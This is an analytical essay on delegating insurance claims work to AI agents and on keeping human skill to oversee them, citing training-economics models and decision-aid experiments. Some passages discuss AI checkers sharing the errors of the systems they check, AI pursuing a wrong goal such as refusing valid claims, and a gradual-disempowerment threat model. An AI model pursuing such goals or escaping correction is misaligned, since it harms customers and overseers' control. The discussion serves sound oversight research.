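Suppose the handler decides, after months of checking, to let an agent settle all claims under £500. She knows its record, wants the time for difficult claims and can withdraw the permission whenever she likes. She seems to keep her agency, as a manager does when handing work to a capable colleague, because she set the goal, chose for her own reasons and changed how the department works. Sharma and colleagues also hold that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering, and neither is losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, that a person no longer needs to act on her values.

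Organisations already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies this to AI with a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take by itself. At the boundary the agent must ask, and beyond it the agent must escalate or do nothing. The required certainty can rise with the stakes. A claims handler might let the agent settle a £200 claim if the claim is at least 95 per cent likely to meet every condition, but require 99 per cent for a £450 claim. She would make fewer decisions, but each rule would apply to hundreds of claims, so her influence over outcomes could grow.

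The case against rests on defining agency as a capacity. A handler who has not assessed a small claim for three years may still have the right to withdraw her permission, but no longer be able to do the work or recognise when the agent is doing it badly. She chose to delegate each time, but together those choices may have left her unable to take the work back. Willing delegation can also be poorly informed, since people often misjudge their own abilities. The approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study also support this argument, since they were high before people had reason for regret.

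She therefore keeps her agency after delegating if she would find out that the agent had got worse, could still judge what to do about it, and could take the work back without excessive difficulty or expense. She need not be able to settle every claim herself, provided that experts who can do so still exist and she can afford to hire one. Her right to withdraw the permission is worth very little if she would learn of a problem only from a newspaper.

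At work, though, the person who delegates a decision is often not the person who used to make it. The insurer may hand small claims to an AI agent for good reasons and keep full power to reverse that choice, while its claims handlers never agreed to it and cannot undo it. The insurer may then control its claims as fully as before, even though its handlers have less agency.

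## The argument for preserving human skill

An insurer that lets an AI agent settle small claims stays in control only while somebody can tell that the agent has got worse and could take the work back. The argument for preserving human skill starts from this dependence and has four premises:

1. AI will sometimes be wrong, unavailable or aimed at the wrong goal, in ways that matter.
2. Noticing and repairing these failures takes people who could do much of the work themselves.
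3. That ability fades, or never forms, without practice.
4. Left to themselves, employers and workers provide too little practice.

Organisations or public bodies should deliberately preserve a skill if all four conditions hold for it. If any condition fails, this argument doesn't apply, though people may still want to keep a craft they enjoy.

### How often AI still fails

Evidence that AI can't do something goes out of date within months. In their 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues listed novel problems among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage. They did so partly because leading systems scored under 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, when it came out in 2025. The best score on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7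 per cent by September with the foundation's standard set-up.

AI systems can also work for longer without help. METR measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The review reports that this length doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026, METR estimated the task length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure.

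But succeeding half the time is a low standard for an insurer. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord (2025), who found that METR's data fit an exponential model, in which a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If it completes half of 16-hour tasks, it would complete 84 per cent of four-hour tasks and reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. These figures are rough because METR tests mostly software tasks and newer systems may not follow the same curve. Even at 99 per cent, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would get 1,000 wrong.

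Making AI more capable doesn't correct a wrong goal. If a manager configures an assistant to keep payouts down, a more capable one will find more grounds for refusing claims. People therefore still need the skill to find AI's errors, although for short, routine tasks the remaining errors may soon cost less than the staff time needed to find them.

### Whether checking takes someone who can do the work

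People can often check work they could not do. A finished sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve, and software can check every line of a formal mathematical proof. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give games, algorithmic search and formal proofs as areas where an objective test of correctness lets AI produce new knowledge without human effort.

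A second program can check some parts of an insurance claim, such as whether the settlement adds up and whether the letter quotes the right clause. Checking whether the AI's summary left out something important is much harder and can take nearly as much skill as writing the summary, because the reviewer has to read the plumber's report and know that a sudden failure of the joint matters.

The insurer could give that job to another AI. Suppose the first system gets 5 claims in 100 wrong and a second catches 80 per cent of those errors, leaving 1. If two of the five errors have a cause that misleads both systems, the second catches 80 per cent of the other three, leaving 2.6. Shared errors are likely because different language models tend to give more similar answers than different people do. Two systems both instructed to keep payouts down would also agree on wrongful refusals.

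AI checkers can still greatly reduce the number of people an insurer needs, but someone has to test the checker on claims for which experts have established the right answers. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano calls the skill level a person needs to supervise AI the "supervision threshold", and expects it to keep rising. People below it compete with AI but cannot oversee it. The premise is therefore sound for a limited number of experts in work where correctness is hard to test, but there is no good reason to extend it to everyone who uses AI.

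### Calculators, satnavs and chatbots

Studies of calculators in classrooms and of older adults' use of technology both point to benefits, and they are still the best evidence against the idea that people lose skills they hand to a tool. Plato condemned writing because he thought people would stop using their memories, but few would now say literacy made people less able to think.

Benge and Scullin's (2025) result for older adults is an association, so part of it may arise because people whose memory is failing give up computers. Margondai and colleagues also cite Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. A person can lose their sense of direction while their mind otherwise stays healthy.

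The calculator studies are harder to dismiss because they measured the skills that calculators might have eroded. Generative AI may still differ from calculators in how schools and employers can respond to it. According to Fan, earlier machines took over simpler mental work, and education adapted by teaching the harder work that machines could not do. Learners can now hand over much of that harder work too. In 574,740 student conversations with Claude, students most often delegated creating (39.8 per cent) and analysing (30.2 per cent). These figures don't show that the students learned less, and Fan concludes that the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction.

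The premise is best supported for newcomers who take finished answers from AI, and for knowledge that experienced people stop using altogether. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies suggest that it is weak for experts who still do a good share of their work without AI.

### Who pays for training

Employers have always had a reason to train too little. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that if a firm pays to teach generally useful skills, it may lose the trained worker to a rival. Garicano explains that professional firms dealt with this by having trainees do useful work while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered her salary and her training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

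*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. It assumes that a trainee has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for the training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo explains that AI has two opposite effects. It raises the floor by doing the simple tasks trainees used to do, and it may raise the ceiling by making a fully trained person more productive.

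Their result depends on the ratio between the yearly output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, the employer has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI may end the career path.

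A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee can produce *x* in a year and could produce *X* when fully trained. She works unpaid and can leave at any time with what she knows. At an interest rate *r*, extra knowledge that raises her yearly output by d*x* is worth d*x*/*r* to her, and she gives up *x*d*t* by working for a short time d*t*. She stays only if her employer teaches her fast enough for her output to grow at rate *r*. An employer who starts her at *x*₀ and teaches no faster than that takes ln(*X*/*x*₀)/*r* years to train her fully, and the present value of her work to him is *x*₀ln(*X*/*x*₀)/*r*. This is highest when *x*₀ = *X*/*e*, so he gives her about 37 per cent of the knowledge at once and the rest in exchange for her labour.

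AI matters when it can match a trainee at that starting level. The employer must then train her up to AI's level for free, which leaves less training to sell. The table assumes an interest rate of 10 per cent, and its output figures are invented.

| Yearly output when fully trained | Yearly output AI can match | Ratio | Years of training | Value of her work to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
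| £100,000 | £20,000 | 5.0 | 10 | £368,000 |
| £100,000 | £60,000 | 1.7 | 5.1 | £306,000 |
| £100,000 | £80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | £179,000 |
| £150,000 | £60,000 | 2.5 | 9.2 | £550,000 |
| £200,000 | £60,000 | 3.3 | 10 | £736,000 |

If teaching a trainee costs £200,000 of senior staff's time, the employer stops training when AI can match £80,000 of a £100,000 output. The £150,000 row has a ratio below *e*, yet training is more profitable there than in the first row, so training can continue below *e* even though the guarantee ends there. Shorter training also benefits the trainee, as long as the employer still offers it.

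The result would weaken if trainees could borrow or sign a binding promise to stay. Kellogg Insight mentions grants, loans, and agreements to work for lower pay after training. Singapore already refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Garicano.

### Who learns from whom

Automation can harm training even if no junior loses a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that novices learn by working beside an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. In the model, each novice has one mentor, and each mentor takes one novice for every task that machines can't do.

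If there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each practising expert needs five novices, the best 20 experts train everyone. If machines then take over a fifth of the novices' work, each practising expert needs only four. The best 20 experts train 80 novices, and the other 20 novices go to the experts ranked 21st to 25th, who could not hire anyone before. All 100 novices still have work and output rises at once, but the next generation has learned from slightly worse mentors on average.

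In the model, the lost learning adds up over time. If skill follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, in which a few people are far better than the rest, skills rise by 71 per cent a generation when each mentor trains five novices (5^⅓ = 1.71) and by 59 per cent when each trains four.

Novices would pay to stay with the best mentors, but they have no savings and can't borrow against unwritten know-how. Because their wages can't go below zero, the best experts don't account for the full value of the training places they cut. The effect reverses if automation frees enough of an expert's time to run two projects with four novices each. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, but concedes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go.

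Some evidence supports the assumption about mentors. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) at a large American firm, in which younger engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. The baseline model leaves out learning from AI itself, but the customer-support agents who stayed faster during outages seem to have learned this way. If an AI assistant can pass on what the best handlers know, having a mediocre mentor matters less.

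### The collapse of shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues model a loss that extends beyond one employer or trainee. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge that a community shares, such as how pipes corrode, and knowledge of the particular case. A claims handler who works hard on a case gains both kinds of knowledge, but only her knowledge of the case benefits her directly. Her additions to the shared knowledge help her successors, so she doesn't consider them when deciding how much effort to make.

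An AI that gives a handler information about her case reduces what she gains from her own effort. She then makes less effort, so less new knowledge enters the shared stock of knowledge while the world keeps changing. The stock shrinks, which makes effort even less rewarding for the next group of handlers.

The economists measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision *X*, the inverse of the variance in what people know. If effort adds *E* to the precision and change in the world adds *Σ*² to the variance, the next period's stock *X*′ follows from 1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *Σ*². With *Σ*² at 0.1, a stock of 5 stays level if effort adds 5 each period. If effort adds only 2.5, the stock falls towards 3.9. It falls further once people respond to the smaller stock by making less effort.

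Whether the stock, *X*, can fall to zero depends on *ε*, the elasticity of effort: the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 per cent. When *X* is close to zero, keeping it level takes effort proportional to *X*², but people choose effort proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2). If *ε* is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort as *X* falls, so a small stock declines to zero. A sufficiently accurate AI then makes the stock fall to zero from any starting level. If *ε* is below 4, a small stock recovers, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which it settles and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off.

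The result depends mostly on three assumptions: that case knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and that everyone is alike and lives for one period. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second by letting AI generate some general knowledge of its own. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as AI's advice on individual cases improves.

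Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, disputes the third. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to maintain knowledge and pass it on, and who don't stop because AI has made individual cases easier. Their steady contribution would prevent the collapse to zero, for the same mathematical reason that AI-generated knowledge would. This is a good argument against total collapse, but it doesn't rule out the smaller loss, and these people must themselves have learned from somebody.

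Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on how people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The decline fits the theory, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or spent the time they saved on harder work that also produces public knowledge.

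The three models give good reasons to expect too little training, since trainees can't pay for it and employers and workers don't capture all its benefits, but they don't measure the shortfall. An insurer that will need senior handlers in ten years also has its own reason to train some. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) leaves open whether firms will rebuild their career ladders or hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgement elsewhere.

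### Expertise as directing machines

Perhaps firms should teach people to direct AI instead of trying to preserve the old skills. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) argues that expertise is changing into "orchestration", the ability to guide AI systems, judge what they produce and take responsibility for the result. The paper describes three stages, in which a practitioner realises what AI makes possible, learns where to trust it, and then redesigns her work around it.

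One of their examples is an eight-year-old who made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and a music generator. She learned to instruct the tools and to notice when the lyrics didn't express what she meant, but she didn't learn to compose. Another is a construction manager with 15 years' experience who read an AI's draft and objected that people would know he hadn't written it.

The two cases support different conclusions. The girl could direct the tools without the older skill because she was the judge of what she wanted to say, but the manager relied on years of dealing with colleagues. A claims handler's position is closer to his, because her refusal of a claim can be wrong even if she is happy with it. Rousse and Scapini concede that AI may erode the junior jobs in which people develop the judgement needed for orchestration. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology,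 makes the point more strongly, arguing that senior judgement grows out of early struggles with explanation, error and uncertainty.

If people can develop judgement by directing AI, trainees can skip much of the work they used to do. Such learning seems most likely where trainees soon find out whether the AI was right. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a career in outsourced customer service in which juniors first handle cases that an AI voice agent passes on, then evaluate the agent's work, so they practise on AI output instead of ordinary calls. Nobody has shown that this produces equally good supervisors. The pilots who kept their skills by actively supervising automation had already learned to fly, so their example is evidence that supervision can maintain a skill, but not that it can teach one.

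Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could lower the barriers to work in fields such as health care, law and the skilled trades, which is a benefit to weigh against the loss of skill. Long apprenticeships train those they admit but also keep people out, so requiring every newcomer to master all the old skills would lose part of that benefit.

### Gradual disempowerment

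In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) fear that the same drift could happen to a whole society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's needs. People who lose influence in one area also find it harder to keep in another, for example when firms that no longer need workers lobby a government that no longer needs workers' taxes. People could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if no AI system seizes power.

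Competition drives the process because a firm that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier account by Critch and Russell (2023), in which companies automate internally to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption even as it disrupts the societies around it. This is a real weakness, since building AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society in serious decline might stop supplying them. However, a stalled AI industry would not automatically restore people's influence. Critics can also reply that people keep power through votes, property and law even when nobody needs their labour, as pensioners do. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other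 people's work and taxes.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, preserving skill is only a small part of the remedy. They argue that people have influence because institutions need them, so a handler who can assess claims perfectly has little influence if the insurer doesn't need her to. Skill helps mainly by making it possible to take work back from AI, which makes a threat to do so more credible. The case for keeping expert claims handlers doesn't depend on this larger argument, and is stronger without it.

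### Skills to keep and skills to let go

The four premises apply to particular skills rather than whole jobs. At the insurer, these skills include assessing a leak from photographs, noticing that a file doesn't fit its label, and knowing which missing fact would change the decision. Mistakes in these tasks can cost a tenant thousands of pounds and stay hidden for years, and no simple test reveals them. A newcomer who always starts from the AI's summary may never learn to spot them. The argument also covers the ability to say what a fair settlement would be, because someone needs that ability to recognise when an AI is pursuing the wrong goal.

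The argument does not justify preserving people's skill at adding up a settlement, finding a clause in the policy or wording a polite letter. Software can check the sums and the clause, and any literate colleague can tell whether the letter is rude. The argument also does not justify preserving a skill that people could relearn in time to deal with a failure.

Keeping people in practice can also lead to more mistakes. In the invented record at the start, a handler got 93 claims in 100 right with the assistant and 71 without it. If she decided one claim in five alone to stay in practice, and nobody checked those decisions, customers would receive 4.4 more wrong decisions per 100 claims. An insurer can reduce that number by preserving the skill in some of its handlers instead of all forty, provided enough skilled handlers remain to cover absences, train successors and take over the difficult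 claims when the assistant fails.

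## Working practices meant to preserve skill and judgement

If an insurer wants some of its claims handlers to stay able to assess a leak, it has to change how they work with the AI assistant, because ordinary use gives them little reason to practise. Most experiments on such changes measure judgement on the case at hand. A few also test what people can do without the assistant a few minutes later, and none tracks skill over years.

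### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A claims handler who must record her verdict before seeing the assistant's has to read the file rather than simply adopt the assistant's verdict. If the two verdicts differ, she has her own reasons to compare with the assistant's. This requirement is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick response at the moment of decision and makes the person think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

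Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

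When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those with a forcing step. People without AI were right 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing made up less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the meals, the two groups with AI were almost level, at 56 per cent without forcing and 57 per cent with it. The group with forcing must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. Results for the three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so answering first may be no better than a short wait.

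Experts who answer before seeing an AI's assessment may stick to their answer too firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight had to give a provisional diagnosis first. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5 per cent of those the AI disagreed with.

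When the radiologists kept an answer that differed from the AI's, they were probably wrong most of the time. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11 per cent of findings. A finding is either present or absent, so one side was right in each disagreement. Given the overall accuracy of 94 per cent for the AI and 90 per cent for the radiologists, the AI was right in about two cases out of three. This is approximate, because the "right" answers came from a majority vote among other radiologists, who often disagreed. Deciding first did not take longer, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image.

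In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, some participants had already chosen an answer when the AI's recommendation appeared. Most kept their answer, which helped if it was right and hurt if it was wrong. When the recommendation was right and their answer was wrong, 51 kept their answer and 15 switched. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 kept a right answer and 2 switched to a wrong one. Confidence may explain part of this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, though this exploratory result comes from only 27 people.

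People who first make their own estimate may still move towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their independent estimate towards the AI's, whether or not this improved the estimate. Forcing steps can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients.

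Whether people should start alone also depends on how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to reach a decision from a set of conflicting documents and justify it in an essay. Participants had a language model for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none. Those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents when they had 30 minutes, but with only 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. A handler with 8 minutes per file might therefore make worse decisions if her employer makes her answer before consulting the AI and gives her no extra time.

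The assistant should also not see her verdict before it produces its own, because *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that doctors' own assessments can make an AI's advice better or worse. She should start from the raw file. Trattner proposes an "evidence-first" interface that presents evidence and asks for a judgement before it reveals the AI's verdict, but if the AI chose the evidence, that selection has already framed the claim.

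### Partial, delayed or costly help

A penalty for asking for help gives people a reason to try the problem themselves first. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this with 124 adults who solved logic puzzles, each with five clues that determined the order of six objects. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then worked alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned one point for a solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

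The researchers assigned the price at random, so differences between the groups are evidence of what the price did:

- Requests: participants made 6.67 requests on average when help was cheap and 3.33 when it was dear.
- Improvement: from the first phase to the last, people without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with dear AI 1.66 and those with cheap AI 1.32.
- Speed afterwards: once the AI had gone, people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 87 after dear help and 92 after none. Accuracy was the same in all three groups.

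The first two results are in the expected direction but weak. The gap in requests and the gap in improvement between cheap AI and no AI reach only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, or about 0.14 and 0.20 respectively on the usual two-sided test. The evidence for slower answers is stronger (p = 0.01 or below).

The paper's most quotable result is only a correlation. In the last phase, people who had used the AI placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. But using it was voluntary, and the 33 of 82 people with access who never asked for help may have been better at puzzles or keener to solve them. People also improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working before they asked, but this too is a correlation, and it only just differs from zero. The number of requests had no association with improvement once the analysis allowed for initial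 ability.

Wu and colleagues suggest that software should encourage a first attempt, delay its help or give hints. Their experiment varied only the price, so it did not test these features, but the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial is good evidence for hints. But giving less help is not always safer. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied on wrong answers less when AI gave a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it gave a complete solution, perhaps because complete solutions are easier to check.

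The AI can also stay silent unless its advice is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found in a large experiment that people made better decisions with such a system than with constant advice, and that it also helped them learn. But the system has to predict when a person is about to make a mistake, which is hard on the unusual claims where the AI itself is unreliable.

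An insurer can't realistically charge its claims handlers for AI advice, so it would have to impose a delay or an extra form instead. A handler with a daily quota could avoid both by pasting the file into a chatbot on her phone. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies similarly used AI despite instructions not to.

### Explanations that contrast two answers

Most systems explain their advice by listing the reasons for it. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI's answer is better than the one the person probably had in mind. A claims handler who suspects a burst pipe might read, "The kitchen flooded suddenly, which suggests a burst pipe, but the corrosion around the joint took years to form." She learns which clue she misread without having to find it in a list of things she already knew.

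In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 online workers. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictitious people. They made five choices alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone. The researchers trained a model on other people's unaided choices to predict the likely human answer.

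| Help during the 14 middle choices | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human answer | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% |

The difference between 39 and 47 per cent is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference between 43 and 47 per cent is not. While the AI was available, accuracy was similar with the predicted contrast (56 per cent) and with ordinary explanations (58 per cent), so learning did not trade off against accuracy.

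Contrastive explanations did not improve judgement. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Those who had answered first followed it about as often (59 per cent), even though answering first had reduced over-reliance in the experiment with meals. A direct argument against a person's own answer may persuade them to give it up when they shouldn't. This experiment also used alternatives that were deliberately worse than the AI's wrong answers, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer.

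The last test came immediately after the practice, and none of the participants were professionals. The method also depends on predicting well what people would choose, and an experienced handler may learn nothing from a contrast with a beginner's mistake. But it takes her very little time, unlike most of these practices.

### Scheduled unassisted work and simulation

The aviation industry has long used practice to maintain pilots' skills. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when their workload is low. This advice seems too narrow, because the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with navigation and faults than with flying by hand. An insurer could make a similar mistake by switching off its AI assistant on quiet days, when claims handlers would mostly practise on easy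 claims.

Nobody appears to have tested scheduled practice as a remedy for skill loss caused by AI. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Japan come closest, but neither assigned doctors different amounts of unaided work, so they don't show how much doctors need to keep their skills.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports recommendations, rather than findings, that radiologists read each scan and write down their impression before seeing the AI's, and that they learn from cases where the two disagree.

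When handlers practise on real claims, the insurer can limit the risk to customers by having the assistant check each decision before the letter goes out. Simulation avoids this risk, for example by having a handler assess ten unusual closed claims a month and then see the right answers. At 25 minutes each, this would take about four hours, or 2 to 3 per cent of her working time. However, she may take less care over real claims than in an exercise.

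### Rotation, records and junior work

Suppose the insurer wants eight of its forty handlers to work without AI at any time. In the practice-and-decay model, if it rotates them monthly, everyone practises a fifth of the time and settles at a skill of about 0.50. If the same eight always work without AI, they stay at 0.83 while the other 32 lose nearly all their skill. Nobody has compared the two in practice, but rotation suits an insurer that wants every handler to notice errors in her own files, and a permanent group suits one that needs a few experts.

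Recording disagreements with the AI gives managers a list of claims worth reviewing again. It can also give claims handlers more authority if the insurer holds each disputed letter until a colleague has read the file. But in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The drop was equivalent to rejecting about 14 per cent of the recommendations that other workers accepted. Using the log in appraisals could therefore lead handlers to disagree to look independent, or agree to avoid paperwork. The insurer should keep the log out of appraisals and check later whether the handler or the AI was right, so that staff can learn from the disagreements.

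Herrmann draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI estimates when machines will need repair. Specialists interpreted the AI's output together, adapted their workflows and refined the rules for improving the system. Herrmann derives ten patterns for organising such work and presents them as possible variations, not best practice. Citing older research on job design, Herrmann also recommends that people keep whole tasks, from preparation to checking the result, rather than only marginal ones.

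For junior staff, this would mean reserving some claims for them to handle from the first photograph to the letter, with an experienced colleague to correct their work. This is sensible given the evidence on never-skilling, but the insurer pays for slower work and the colleague's time. The insurer will be tempted to give juniors only unimportant claims, which may teach them little.

Another untested proposal is for a professional body to decide which skills its members must keep, and to test those skills without AI. A firm that trains people may lose them to a rival, and a shared requirement would ease this problem because every firm would bear the cost. Practitioners are also more likely than a software vendor to know which skills matter when something goes wrong. But established members may choose skills that keep newcomers out, or go on testing skills that nobody needs any more.

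The simplest measure is to warn people that AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that a warning may reduce the harm without removing it.

### How the practices compare

| Practice | What it mainly protects | Evidence | Cost in speed |
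|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Judgement; framing too if the person starts from the raw file | Several experiments, mixed results | None to moderate |
| Partial, delayed or costly help | Skill | Good for hints in school; weak for price | Moderate |
| Contrastive explanations | Skill | One large experiment, short-term | Very low |
| Scheduled unassisted work | Skill, and framing if no AI summary comes first | Untested as a remedy | High on those cases |
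| Simulation with unusual cases | Skill | Untested as a remedy | A few hours a month |
| Recording disagreements | Judgement; authority if a dispute stops the action | Recommendation; one study of side effects | Low, plus second readings |
| Protected junior tasks | Skill of newcomers | Recommendation | High at first |
| Skills set by a professional body | Skill | Proposal | Depends on the requirements |

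No single practice protects all four, so an insurer would have to combine some of them. With only contrastive explanations and simulation, for example, a handler would still have no way to stop a wrong payment.

### Why people drop the practices that work

People tend to dislike being made to think first. The online workers who judged meals rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study found the AI less useful when they had to answer first. In the exercise experiment, people who got a contrast after giving their own answer felt less competent and less free than those who got it beforehand, though they learned about as much. A vendor that wants satisfied users therefore has good reason to remove such steps.

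Users can't easily tell what helps them, either. In the exercise experiment, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Zhi and colleagues found that the timing of people's access to the language model affected the quality of their essays but hardly changed how they rated their own critical thinking. A staff survey about a new practice will therefore mostly measure whether people find it pleasant.

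The figures may also support her. Suppose forcing makes handlers 19 points more accurate when the AI is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right, as the results with meals imply. Forcing then improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong on 5 claims in 100, forcing would add nearly four mistakes per 100 claims. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and may be partly due to chance, but some loss is plausible, and on this calculation the case for dropping the practice gets stronger as AI improves.

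Average accuracy doesn't account for the cost of each mistake or any skill that the practice preserves. An insurer could therefore require handlers to decide before consulting the AI only on claims where a wrong refusal would be expensive, plus a small random sample of the rest. Even then, the delay would cost it money immediately, while the loss of handlers' skill might not for years. Herrmann notes that managers must be convinced that the extra effort is worthwhile, and expects the greatest benefit in firms that strive for continuous improvement. A department under pressure to clear a backlog will probably drop the practice first and may never find out what skill its staff lost as a result.

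## Study designs that could measure the shift

Firms rarely test what their staff can do without AI. Fan sets out what is missing with a few symbols, which apply to a claims handler and her AI assistant as follows:

- *Z* is the form of help the insurer assigns. The assistant may give a verdict, offer hints or comment on her own draft.
- *A* is the actual division of mental work, meaning which parts of the planning, writing, checking and correcting she does herself.
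- *Y* is the output, such as a decision or a letter.
- *K*₀ and *K*₁ are her unassisted ability before and after a period of use, including how long it lasts and whether she can apply it to new kinds of claim.

The insurer chooses *Z* but can only influence *A*.

AI companies' usage logs cover millions of conversations and record *Y* and rough signs of *A*, but they include no tests without AI, so nobody can calculate *K* from them. Short experiments measure *K*₁ − *K*₀, but usually with a thousand people or fewer and over a session or a few weeks. Neither measures how unassisted ability changes over years of ordinary work. Fan, who focuses mainly on learners, knows of no system that estimates this.

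The logs also over-represent skilled work. Fan compared Anthropic's usage data with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 per cent in occupations that require a degree and below 1 per cent in those that require little preparation. Even in the skilled occupations, the logs don't record whether a user already knows the work or is still learning it.

### Randomised access followed by a withdrawal test

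Researchers can give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group, take it away later and test everyone without it. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in their test scores (*K*₁) is evidence of how access to AI affected people's ability to work without it.

The comparison fails if the two groups stop being alike. This happened in Liu and colleagues' first experiment with fractions, when they excluded people unevenly from the two groups. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, so that both groups saw the screen change before the final problems.

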